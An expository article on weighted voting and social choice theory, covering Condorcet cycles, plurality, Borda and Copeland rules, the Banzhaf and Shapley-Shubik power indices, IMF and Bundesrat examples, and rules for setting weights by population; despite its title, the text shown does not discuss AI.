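# Combining the preferences of groups with unequal votes, and its use in AI alignment

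## What happens when groups with unequal votes rank the same options?

In weighted voting, some participants cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, member countries of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have votes that depend on their financial contributions, and a disciplined party in parliament casts the votes of all its seats together. When such a body chooses between two options, the side with more votes wins. With three or more options, different reasonable ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners. Social choice theory, which goes back to eighteenth-century France, studies these methods of turning the separate preferences of a group's members into one collective preference or choice.

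### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose three groups share 100 votes and have to choose among three options, x, y and z.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | x | y | z |
| B | 35 | y | z | x |
| C | 25 | z | x | y |

Each row contains a ranking, which orders the options from best to worst without ties. Rankings must be transitive, so a group that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. The three rankings make up a preference profile. A group's number of votes is its weight, and a group that casts all its weight for one ranking is a bloc. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) treat a weight as a number of identical ballots, so A's 40 votes have the same effect as 40 people each submitting the ranking x, y, z. Any voting rule for individuals therefore also works for weighted groups if each group's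 ranking is copied once for every vote it has.

The simplest way to use the rankings is to compare the options two at a time. One option beats another by weighted majority if the groups that prefer it hold more than half the total weight. As a formula for x against y, let v be +1 for a group that prefers x and −1 for a group that prefers y, and let w be the group's weight. Then x wins if the sum of w × v over all the groups is positive. A and C prefer x to y and B does not, so the sum is 40 − 35 + 25 = 30, and x beats y by 65 votes to 35. A and B both prefer y to z, so y beats z by 75 to 25. But z beats x by 60 to 40, because B and C prefer z to x, even though x beats y and y beats z.

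The result is a majority cycle: x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with the same three rankings, each held by a third of the voters, so unequal weights are not the cause. Each group's preferences are consistent. The cycle comes from the majorities, which, as Felsenthal (2010) points out, consist of different people: A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x.

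An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons is a Condorcet winner. Here there is none, because whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Groups with a combined 60 votes prefer z to x, groups with 75 prefer y to z, and groups with 65 prefer x to y. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but an arbitrary one, because whichever option enters last wins. If y meets z first, y wins and then loses to x. If x meets y first, x wins and then loses to z. If z meets x first, z wins and then loses to y. Many other profiles contain no cycle. Whether a profile contains one depends on both the rankings and the weights.

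### What the common voting rules choose

Three well-known rules each give a different answer for this profile. Plurality, the most widely used rule, counts only first places. The Borda rule, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot, so three options get 2, 1 and 0 points. The Copeland rule counts how many pairwise majority comparisons each option wins.

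| Option | First places (plurality) | Borda points | Pairwise wins (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 105 | 1 |
| y | 35 | 110 | 1 |
| z | 25 | 85 | 1 |

Plurality chooses x and Borda chooses y. Option y gets 40 × 1 Borda points from group A, 35 × 2 from group B and none from group C, for a total of 110. Some authors award 3, 2 and 1 points instead, which adds 100 to every total and leaves the order unchanged. Copeland ends in a three-way tie, as it must when three options form a cycle, so a further rule has to break the tie. Kurz and colleagues break ties alphabetically for mathematical convenience, which would make x the winner here only because it comes first in the alphabet.

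The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes a second way to calculate Borda scores, which is to add up the votes an option receives in all its pairwise comparisons, including the ones it loses. Option y receives 35 votes against x and 75 against z, which again gives 110, while x receives 65 against y and 40 against z, which gives 105. Copeland counts only that y won once and lost once. Borda also counts the size of y's win over z, which is enough to put y ahead.

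In this example, plurality selects x, although 60 of the 100 votes rank z above x, because it counts only first places. Under Borda, the result between x and y depends on z, even though z finishes last. If z withdraws, x beats y by 65 to 35 under each of these rules. Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951), which applies to three or more options, partly concerns this kind of dependence.

The rules can disagree even without a cycle. The mathematician Donald Saari, who defends the Borda rule, argues that when equal numbers of voters hold the three rankings of a cycle, their votes should cancel out, because the symmetry gives no reason to prefer any option. In the example, cancelling 25 votes from each group removes the cycle and leaves 15 votes from A for x, y, z and 10 from B for y, z, x. Option x is now a Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 15 to 10, yet Borda still puts y first,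 with 35 points to 30. The remaining disagreement is about what a group decision should reflect. A supporter of x can say that a majority prefers x to every other option. A supporter of y can answer that none of the remaining voters ranks y last, whereas the minority ranks x last.

With more options, different voting rules can produce even more winners from the same rankings. Kurz and colleagues give an example in which four groups with 5, 3, 2 and 2 votes rank five options. Plurality, Borda and Copeland each choose a different option, and antiplurality, which selects the option with the fewest last-place votes, chooses a fourth. So we can't predict what a distribution of votes will lead to without knowing the voting rule.

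### Two options, and what unequal votes give up

With only two options the case for simple majority rule, one vote each, is much stronger. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as follows:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots with one another.
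- **Neutrality:** if all the voters switch sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** a change of vote in an option's favour never hurts that option, and it breaks a tie in its favour.

Weighted majority rule keeps the first, third and fourth conditions, provided that every group has some weight, but it gives up anonymity. Suppose three groups have 60, 25 and 15 votes, and the first votes for x while the other two vote for y. Then x wins. If the first two groups exchange ballots, y wins, even though the three ballots are the same as before. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, remarks that weighted voting violates anonymity "by deliberate design". For example, a company that gives votes to shares wants the result to depend on which shareholder cast which ballot.

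Groups with unequal votes can still have equal influence, however. With 40, 35 and 25 votes, any two groups outvote the third, so a choice between two options turns out as it would if each group had one vote, and exchanging ballots changes nothing. The inequality matters once there are three options. Under plurality, A's favourite wins whenever B and C disagree about first place, and if A and B exchange rankings, the winner changes from x to y. Because a group's influence can differ from its number of votes, theorists have devised power indices, which measure how often a group's vote decides the outcome.

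A dictator is a group whose strict preference always becomes the collective preference, whatever the others prefer. Under pairwise weighted majority, any group with more than half the votes is a dictator. Under the Borda rule, a majority may not be enough. If a group with 60 votes ranks x, y, z and the remaining 40 votes go to y, z, x, then y beats x by 140 points to 120, even though the larger group prefers x.

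The second position is that of a vetoer, a group that belongs to every winning coalition. A winning coalition is a set of groups whose joint weight reaches the quota, the total weight that one option needs to beat another. With a quota of 51 votes in the example, no group is a vetoer, because the other two can always win without it. If the quota rises to 61, B and C together fall one vote short, so A belongs to every winning coalition. A can then block any decision, though it still cannot impose one. The United States holds this position in the IMF. According to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*, it has roughly 16% of the votes, and major institutional decisions require 85%. All the other members together have about 84%, so they cannot reach that quota without the United States.

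### Weighted people and voting blocs

So far each group has had a single ranking, which is a strong assumption if group A stands for 40 people. Its 40 votes could be a headcount, with each member's ballot counted separately. Or the group could first decide internally and then have a representative cast all 40 votes together, which is called two-tier voting.

The two differ once members of the same group disagree. Suppose that only 25 of A's 40 members rank x, y, z, while the other 15 share C's ranking of z, x, y. The members of B and C remain unanimous. If A decides by internal majority, it still casts all 40 votes as a bloc for x, y, z.

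| | A votes as a bloc | A's members vote separately |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 65 to 35 | 65 to 35 |
| y against z | 75 to 25 | 60 to 40 |
| z against x | 60 to 40 | 75 to 25 |
| First places for x, y, z | 40, 35, 25 | 25, 35, 40 |
| Borda points for x, y, z | 105, 110, 85 | 90, 95, 115 |

Under bloc voting, the 15 dissenters do worse than if they had not voted, because they prefer z to both x and y but the bloc adds their votes to the totals against z. When individual votes are counted, z wins under both plurality and Borda. The bloc count makes x the plurality winner, even though 75 of the 100 people prefer z to x. The 25 members of A's majority gain the dissenters' votes and so control 40 votes, or 1.6 each.

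The cycle appears in both columns, but this depends on how the dissenters rank the options. If the 15 had ranked y, x, z instead, a count of individuals would have produced a 50–50 tie between x and y and no cycle. The bloc would have turned that tie into a 65–35 win for x, creating the cycle. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that, in general, forming a bloc eliminates the divisions in which its members would have voted against each other. Whether the members gain power by forming a bloc depends in part on how much those divisions mattered.

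In Germany's Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states vote on federal laws, each state must cast its votes as a bloc. A state has between three and six votes, depending on its population. The Bundesrat puts the total at 69, of which 35 make an absolute majority and 46 a two-thirds majority. The Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting* explains that a state's government has to agree beforehand on how to vote, which can put a coalition under severe strain. If a state's members vote differently from one another, the state's vote is invalid, and the record of the result does not show the disagreement.

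Bloc voting can also defeat an outright majority when there are only two options and all the blocs are the same size. Miller imagines 15 voters in five districts of three, where the party that carries more districts wins. One party takes two districts by 3 to 0 and loses the other three by 1 to 2, so it loses the election with 9 of the 15 votes. If one of its supporters in a safe district exchanges ballots with an opponent in a district it lost, the party still has 9 votes but carries three districts and wins. The result depends on who casts which ballot, so anonymity fails among the voters, even though every person has one vote and every district counts the same. Miller cites the British general election of 1951 and the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 as real examples of such reversals.

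## How much influence does a given voting weight buy?

Groups with 40, 35 and 25 votes have equal influence over a choice between two options, because any two of them outvote the third. In less simple cases, working out how much influence a weight gives takes some counting, which power indices do systematically. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2020) traces informal attempts to measure influence back to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. The two indices in common use date from the middle of the twentieth century.

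### The Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose published the older of the two in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. Suppose groups A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes to pass. A group is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would fall below the quota without it. Seven coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive groups |
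|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | none |

A is decisive in five coalitions, B and C in three each, and D in one. The absolute Banzhaf index divides each count by the number of ways the other groups can vote. Three other groups with two choices each can vote in eight ways, so the values are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Each value is the probability that the group's vote decides the outcome if every other group independently votes yes or no with equal probability. The normalised index divides the counts by their sum, 12, so that the shares add up to one. A then has about 42% of the power, B and C have 25% each, and D has about 8%.

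B has three votes and C has two, but B's extra vote gives it no more influence than C. If C replaces B in any coalition that includes B but not C, the outcome stays the same.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954, in which the groups join a coalition one after another. The pivotal group is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, and a group's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Four groups can join in 24 orders. A is pivotal in ten of them, B and C in six each, and D in two (B-C-D-A and C-B-D-A). The indices are therefore 10/24, 6/24, 6/24 and 2/24, the same as the normalised Banzhaf shares.

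The agreement is a coincidence that comes from having four groups. With n groups, a group that is decisive in a coalition of s members is pivotal in (s − 1)! × (n − s)! orders, where k! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With four groups, this is two orders for a coalition of either two or three members, so every decisive position in the table counts the same.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ when three groups hold 40, 35 and 25 votes and the quota is 61, so that nothing can pass without the largest group. That group is decisive in all three winning coalitions and each of the others in one, so its normalised Banzhaf share is 3/5. Its Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3, because it is pivotal in the four of six possible orders in which it doesn't come first. Both indices give each group a third when the quota is 51, since any two groups can then pass a proposal, and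 when it is above 75, since all three are then needed. As the quota increases, the largest group's power therefore rises and then falls, even though its number of votes stays the same.

For fixed weights, *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) calls this dependence on the quota "not only discontinuous, but highly erratic". One reason is that the weights can produce only a few different games, each defined by its list of winning coalitions. With three groups in order of size and any quota above half, only five games are possible, and with four groups only 14. Power stays constant as long as changes to the weights or the quota leave the game the same, and it jumps when they produce a different one.

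The two indices can differ greatly in a large body. Suppose one shareholder holds 400 of a company's 1,000 votes, 600 others hold one each, and a proposal needs 501. In a random order, the large shareholder is pivotal if between 101 and 500 small ones come before. This happens in 400 of 601 equally likely positions, so the Shapley-Shubik index is about two thirds. The Banzhaf index is calculated as if each small shareholder voted by tossing a coin. The number of yes votes among them is then almost always close to 300, so the large shareholder almost always decides the outcome and the index is practically 1.

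Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about voters' opinions. The Banzhaf index assumes that every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik index, as Kurz and colleagues explain, assumes that every number of yes votes from none to all is equally likely, which implies that voters' opinions are correlated. A vote of 550 small shareholders to 50 is therefore as likely as an even split under the Shapley-Shubik assumption, but almost impossible under the Banzhaf assumption.

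Voting power is sometimes roughly proportional to weight. Under Penrose's limit theorem, which Boratyn and colleagues cite, the ratio between two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows, provided the quota is one half and certain technical assumptions hold. The company doesn't meet these assumptions. Its large shareholder has 400 times as many votes as a small one but far more than 400 times the Banzhaf power. Penrose also used his index to derive a square-root rule for setting weights.

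### Three options or more

Both indices apply to yes-or-no decisions. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of options. A committee game consists of the groups, the options, and a rule that assigns a winner to every preference profile. Two distributions of votes are equivalent under a voting rule if they lead to the same winner for every profile. They are structurally equivalent if the winners match only after relabeling the groups or options.

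The first example is a company with three shareholders who own 6, 5 and 2 million shares. Like the groups with 40, 35 and 25 votes, they have equal influence on a yes-or-no question. But if they use plurality to choose among three candidates for chief executive, the largest shareholder's favourite wins whenever the other two vote for different candidates. With one vote each, three different first choices would produce a tie. Under plurality, a split of 48%, 24% and 28% always produces the same results as the 6-5-2 split, even though the second shareholder has a much smaller share.

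The voting rule can matter more than the weights. In an example by Kurz and colleagues, four rules give four different winning options. The full profile is below.

| Rank | Group 1 (5 votes) | Group 2 (3 votes) | Group 3 (2 votes) | Group 4 (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | d | b | c | c |
| Second | e | c | e | b |
| Third | b | e | a | a |
| Fourth | a | a | d | d |
| Last | c | d | b | e |

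The four rules produce these totals:

| Option | Last places (antiplurality) | Borda points | Pairwise wins (Copeland) | First places (plurality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | **0** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | **28** | 2 | 3 |
| c | 5 | 25 | **3** | 4 |
| d | 3 | 24 | 2 | **5** |
| e | 2 | 27 | 2 | 0 |

Group 1 is the largest group, with five votes. Those votes get it its favourite, d, under plurality, but the Copeland winner is c, its last choice. Antiplurality selects a, which no group ranks first or second.

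### How many different games the weights can produce

Switching between two equivalent distributions of votes does not change any decision, so Kurz and colleagues counted the structurally different games that weights can produce under each rule. A change of weights can matter more under a rule that produces more games.

| Groups | Options | Antiplurality | Borda | Copeland | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
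| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 51 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 505 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | at least 2,251 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 19 | 5,255 | 9 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | over 635,622 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 3 | 263 | over 1,153,448 | 27 | 852 |
| 6 | 3 | at least 33,583 | over 1,153,448 | 138 | over 147,984 |

The entries marked "at least" or "over" are lower bounds, because a complete search was too demanding. Some of the computations ran for more than six months.

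The number of different games under Copeland doesn't depend on the number of options. Only the winner of each pairwise comparison counts, and the winning coalitions determine that winner, so weights that are equivalent for two options remain equivalent for any number. Under plurality, the number of games stops growing once there are as many options as groups, since three groups, for example, can't have more than three favourites. Most of the six plurality games for three groups require an exact tie or a group with exactly half the votes. In the others, either one group has a majority and dictates, or the largest group's favourite wins whenever the other two disagree.

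For the committees in the table, adding a third option increases the number of antiplurality games, but adding enough further options reduces it to the number of groups. With more options than groups, at least one option is nobody's last choice. That option wins with no votes against it, so the number of votes each group has makes no difference, as long as it isn't zero.

Under Borda, a group's votes multiply the points it gives each option, so its size affects the totals even when it changes no majority. Suppose groups with 5, 2 and 1 votes rank the options z, x, y; x, y, z; and y, x, z. Options x and z tie at 10 points, and x wins if ties go to the earlier letter. A sixth vote for the first group gives z 12 points and x 11, so z wins. Under plurality and Copeland, that group is already a dictator with five votes, and a sixth adds nothing. Kurz and colleagues show that, with groups in order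 of size, a distribution is equivalent to 5, 2, 1 under Borda exactly when the largest group has twice the votes of the second plus those of the third, and the second has more than the third. Even a small departure from this equation therefore changes the winner for some set of rankings.

Adding options creates more such thresholds. If one group ranks x just above y, each of its votes gives x a one-point lead. Each vote from a second group that ranks y first and x last reduces that lead by two points with three options, and by four with five options. Each possible gap in the rankings adds another ratio of weights at which the winner can change. For three or more groups, the number of Borda games therefore grows without limit as options are added.

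Borda isn't the most sensitive scoring rule, however. With three groups and three options, a scoring rule can give 1 point for first place, 0 for last place, and any value s from 0 to 1 for second place. Plurality corresponds to s = 0, Borda to s = 0.5 and antiplurality to s = 1. The number of games is 6 for plurality, more than 160 at s = 0.25, 51 for Borda, at least 229 at s = 0.9 and 5 for antiplurality. *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) plots these counts and describes the pattern as M-shaped.

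Some rules that respect pairwise majorities are also more sensitive to weights than Copeland's rule. Black's rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Suppose three groups have weights of either 6, 4 and 3 or 4, 4 and 2. Both sets of weights give the same result in any vote between two options. But if the groups rank three options z, x, y; x, y, z; and y, z, x, the majorities form a cycle, and Black's rule selects z with the first set of weights and x with the second.

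Kurz and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity is good. Sensitivity gives parties a reason to campaign for more seats and investors a reason to buy voting shares, but a committee may care more about other properties of the rule.

### Measuring influence among several options

The number of games shows how much weights can matter but not who gains. *Influence in Weighted Committees*, by Kurz and colleagues, therefore generalises the Banzhaf index. It treats every preference profile as equally likely and measures a group's influence by the probability that the winner changes when that group's ranking is randomly replaced with a different one and the others stay fixed. With three options, even a dictator changes the outcome in only four of five cases, because one of the five other rankings has the same favourite. The paper therefore divides each group's probability by the dictator's, so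 that an influence of 1 means dictatorship and 0 means that the group never matters. With two options, the measure is identical to the absolute Banzhaf index.

Their example is a hiring committee whose three groups have 6, 5 and 3 votes. Suppose the groups rank three applicants b > c > a, a > b > c and c > b > a, respectively. Under Borda, b wins with 20 points to 12 for c and 10 for a. The first group could change the winner by submitting any of four of the five other rankings, and the second group could do so with three, but the third group could not change it with any. Across all 216 profiles, 588 of the first group's possible changes of ranking would change the winner, compared with 864 for a dictator, so the first group's influence is 588/864, or 0.68.

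| Rule | Influence with 3 applicants | Influence with 5 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.80, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0.56, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.38 |
| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |

With two applicants, each group has an influence of 0.5. The plurality figures follow from the fact that the first group decides unless the other two share a favourite. The other two do so with probability 1/3 for three applicants and 1/5 for five. As the number of applicants grows, the largest group, with 6 of 14 votes, approaches dictatorship. Borda is the worst of these rules for the smallest group when there are three applicants. The values in a row don't add up to one because several groups, or none, may be able to change the winner in the same profile.

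A group with a majority should prefer plurality to Borda. More than half the votes make it a dictator under plurality, but under Borda with three options it needs more than two thirds. This is because the group gives x a lead of only one point per vote over y if it ranks x first and y second, while the other voters can give y a lead of two points per vote by ranking y first and x last.

### The election of the IMF's head

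The IMF's Executive Board has 24 directors, each casting the votes of one country or a group of countries. It chooses the Managing Director from a shortlist of three by "a majority of the votes cast". With three candidates there may be no majority, and the IMF didn't specify the procedure even when Kurz and colleagues asked. They compared three interpretations of the rule, using the votes before and after a reform that took effect in 2016. The 24 directors can rank three candidates in more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ ways, so Kurz and colleagues estimated influence from random samples of these rankings.

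| Director for | Votes before reform | Votes after | Plurality | Copeland | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72% | 16.47% | 0.703 | 0.679 | 0.665 |
| Japan | 6.22% | 6.13% | 0.199 | 0.216 | 0.223 |
| China | 3.80% | 6.07% | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| Germany | 5.80% | 5.31% | 0.172 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.80% | 2.01% | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Argentina's group | 1.84% | 1.59% | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.061 |

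The last three columns contain each director's influence after the reform. With about a sixth of the votes, the United States has roughly 70% of a dictator's influence under plurality. It has 2.7 times as many votes as Japan and 3.5 times as much influence. Of the three rules, plurality gives the United States the most influence and every other director the least.

The reform raised China's influence by more than half and reduced Saudi Arabia's by about 27%, while that of the United States hardly changed. Governments had argued over the weights for years, but the choice of voting rule matters more than the reform for 20 of the 24 directors, and that rule is unwritten. For example, the new weights reduced Germany's influence under plurality by 0.013, while replacing plurality with a runoff would raise it by 0.023. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz and colleagues reach a similar result by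 counting how often the winner changes. Switching from the old weights to the new changes the winner in about 5% of all possible profiles, while switching from plurality to Copeland changes it in almost 15%.

### What a priori power leaves out

All these figures describe a priori power, which depends only on the weights and the voting rule. They leave out real directors' allies, trade interests and opinions about the candidates. In an earlier version of *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) concede that power indices have "obvious shortcomings". They refer to the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, who objected to using these indices for the European Union because the indices leave out members' policy preferences and the power to set the agenda.

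The objection applies even in the small example with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, where alliances change each group's power although the weights and the quota stay the same. D is decisive only when B and C vote yes and A votes no. If A and B always vote alike, this never happens, so D's power falls from 1/8 to zero. C loses all its power too, since A and B have seven votes together. If instead B and C always vote alike, and independently of A, D is decisive a quarter of the time, twice as often as its index indicates.

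Defenders reply that the index is meant to assess voting weights before anyone's preferences are known, not to predict who will prevail. Kurz and colleagues call this an assessment from behind a veil of ignorance and say that the results "must not be mistaken for" actual influence in an institution. A constitution usually outlasts the alliances that exist when it is written, so its writers need to know what effect the weights have by themselves. Boratyn and colleagues treat the weights as random too, because designers often choose a quota before anyone knows how large the members will be.

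This is a good defence for the design of rules, but it also limits what one can conclude from the numbers. A figure of 0.70 for the United States doesn't mean that it decides 70% of elections for Managing Director. Comparisons between rules are more informative than individual values, because the same assumptions apply to both rules. But a veil of ignorance doesn't determine which assumptions to make. The shareholder with 400 of 1,000 votes has an index of two thirds or nearly 1, depending on whether one assumes that opinions are correlated. With three or more options, one must also choose a measure. Kurz and colleagues note that other measures also reduce to the Banzhaf index for two options but differ from theirs for more. One could, for instance, count how many different winners a group can bring about.

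## What weights should groups of different sizes or stakes have?

Power indices measure how much influence a set of weights gives each group, but not how much each group should have. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) points out that existing institutions differ on this. In the Electoral College, which elects the American president, votes are roughly proportional to population. California has 11.9% of the population and 10.2% of the votes, while Wyoming has 0.2% of the population and 0.6% of the votes. Under the rules that the Council of the European Union used until 2017, votes grew roughly with the square root of population. Germany had 16.3% of the population and 8.4% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the votes.

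One can judge the weights by whether they give every person equal influence, produce the result that a majority of all the people want, give more votes to those with more at stake, or give more votes to those more likely to be right. To compare the first two standards, suppose four groups with 1, 4, 9 and 16 million members use two-tier voting, and their delegates form a council that votes yes or no by weighted majority.

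### Equal influence for every person

Penrose had the new United Nations in mind when he proposed the first standard together with his power index. A person decides the outcome only if their vote tips their own group and the group's vote tips the council. Penrose wanted the product of the probabilities of these two events to be the same for everyone.

Suppose a group has n members, where n is odd, and each votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin. One member's vote is decisive if the others split evenly, with k on each side. The probability is (2k)!/(k! × k!) divided by 2²ᵏ, which is 1/2 in a group of three and 3/8 in a group of five. For larger groups, Stirling's formula approximates k! as √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ, and the probability simplifies to about 1/√(πk), or √(2/(πn)). This is about one in 1,250 in a group of a million and one in 2,500 in a group of four million.

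If one group is four times as large as another, each of its members has half the chance of tipping their group's vote. To make up for this, the larger group's delegate needs twice the power in the council. More generally, under Penrose's square-root law, each delegate's power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, should be proportional to the square root of the group's size.

With weights proportional to population, the four groups have 1, 4, 9 and 16 votes. The largest group has 16 of the 30 votes and is a dictator, so the 14 million people in the other groups have no influence. Square-root weights give the groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes, and no group has a majority. If a proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes to pass, these weights produce the Banzhaf indices calculated earlier.

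| Members | Chance of tipping own group | Group's Banzhaf index | Chance of deciding the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1/8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 million | 1 in 2,510 | 3/8 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 9 million | 1 in 3,760 | 3/8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 16 million | 1 in 5,010 | 5/8 | 1 in 8,000 |

The result is much more equal than under proportional weights, but members of the second group still have 1.5 times the influence of those in the first and third. Exact equality would require indices in the ratio 1:2:3:4, which none of the 14 possible four-group games has. Penrose's limit theorem implies that the rule works better when there are many groups and none is very large.

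Poland's president and prime minister invoked Penrose's rule in the negotiations over the Treaty of Lisbon. Kurz and colleagues remark that practitioners cite Penrose when it suits their interests.

Critics object that people's votes don't behave like coin tosses, and the calculation is very sensitive to this assumption. If each of a million members independently votes yes with a probability of 51% instead of 50%, the chance of an even split drops from one in 1,250 to about one in 10⁹⁰. Defenders can reply that someone designing a constitution doesn't know which way a group will lean, but that isn't the same as knowing that every group is evenly balanced. If every number of yes votes among the other members is equally likely, as under the Shapley-Shubik assumption, the chance of an even split in a group of n members is exactly 1/n. A member of a group four times as large then has a quarter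 of the chance of tipping it, so the group's delegate needs four times the power to compensate.

### A linear rule for groups with similar opinions

*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for decisions with more than two options, such as setting a tax rate. Each voter has an ideal rate and prefers rates closer to it. Each group's delegate takes the position of the group's median voter, and the council adopts the rate favoured by its weighted median delegate. Only one of a group's n members is the median, so each has a 1/n chance of determining the delegate's position. For all voters to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of being the weighted median must therefore be proportional to n.

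The weights that achieve this depend on how similar the members of a group are. If all 30 million ideal rates come independently from the same distribution, the median of a large group almost always lies close to the centre, where the council's decision also tends to fall. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, by Kurz and colleagues, shows that with many groups, a delegate's chance of being pivotal is then proportional to the delegate's weight times √n. Weights proportional to √n make that chance proportional to n, so the square-root rule holds here too, though for a different reason.

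Suppose that common influences shift the opinions of a whole group together, independently of other groups. The medians of large groups then vary about as much as those of small ones, so the delegates are about equally likely to stand in any order from lowest to highest rate. The Shapley-Shubik index is also calculated by giving every order equal probability, so each group's index should be proportional to its population. When groups are as large as most countries or states, even a weak common influence is enough for this result to hold.

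This linear rule applies to power, so the weights aren't always proportional. In the example, the four indices should be 3%, 13%, 30% and 53%, but proportional weights give the largest group 100% of the power. The closest of the 14 possible games gives the groups 1, 1, 2 and 3 votes and requires 5 of the 7 to pass a proposal. The indices are then 8%, 8%, 25% and 58%, each about five percentage points from its target.

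Kurz and colleagues also argue that a designer should expect voters within a group to be somewhat similar. If voters in different groups were interchangeable, nobody should object to redrawing the boundaries to make all groups the same size, and the question of weights would not arise. The argument isn't conclusive, because countries also keep their borders for reasons unrelated to differences of opinion, but it does show that the independence assumption fits badly with the usual reasons for giving groups their own delegates.

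### Agreement with the popular majority

Under the second standard, the council should decide as a referendum of all 30 million people would. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this, because bloc voting can defeat a popular majority, as in Miller's example of five equal districts. Suppose the groups of 16 and 9 million each support a proposal by 51% to 49%, while the groups of 4 million and 1 million each oppose it by 60% to 40%. The council passes it by 7 votes to 3 under square-root weights and by 25 to 5 under proportional weights, even though 15.25 million people oppose it and only 14.75 million support it. This happens because supporters outnumber opponents by only half a million in the two large groups combined, while opponents outnumber supporters by a million in the two small groups.

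Letting delegations split their votes to match their members' opinions would largely prevent such reversals, but it would also end bloc voting. If blocs remain, the choice of weights can at best keep the council close to public opinion on average. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) measures the distance between the council and public opinion by the democracy deficit, which is the average of (S − the sum of w × v)² over all the votes that might occur. Here S is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes in the whole population, w is a group's weight, and v is, as before, +1 or −1 depending on how the group votes.

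If the groups vote independently, the deficit is smallest when each group's weight equals its average winning margin, meaning the winning side's votes minus the losing side's. The council uses a fixed weight in place of a margin that varies from vote to vote, and the average margin is the fixed weight with the smallest expected squared error.

If each member of a group of n people votes yes or no independently with equal probability, the average margin between yes and no votes is about √(2n/π). That is 800 votes in a group of one million and 3,200 in a group of 16 million, so the best weights are again proportional to the square root of population. Kirsch and Toth then suppose that a religion, a party or the media can give each group a bias t between −1 and 1, so that each member votes yes with probability (1 + t)/2. In a large group, the margin is then about n times the size of t. If biases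 are equally strong on average in all groups, the best weights are proportional to population.

The groups may also respond to events that affect all of them. Kirsch and Toth model this by adding a global bias to each group's own bias. A group's vote then also carries some information about how the other groups' members feel, and this information doesn't depend on the group's size. Each group's best weight is therefore the same constant plus a part proportional to its population. The Electoral College has the same structure, since each state gets two votes for its senators plus a number that depends on its population. Kirsch and Toth believe they are the first to give a theoretical justification for that formula.

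| What the members' votes have in common | Best weights | Shares of the groups with 1, 4, 9 and 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Square root of population | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| A separate bias in each group | Proportional to population | 3%, 13%, 30%, 53% |
| A separate bias plus an equally strong global bias | Constant plus proportional | 12%, 18%, 28%, 42% |

The global bias in the last row takes away the largest group's majority. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) studies a second model, in which voters influence one another directly. It finds that when influence within and between groups is weak, each group's optimal weight is a constant plus a part proportional to the square root of its size. If the influence is strong and positive everywhere, all groups vote alike and any weights are equally good.

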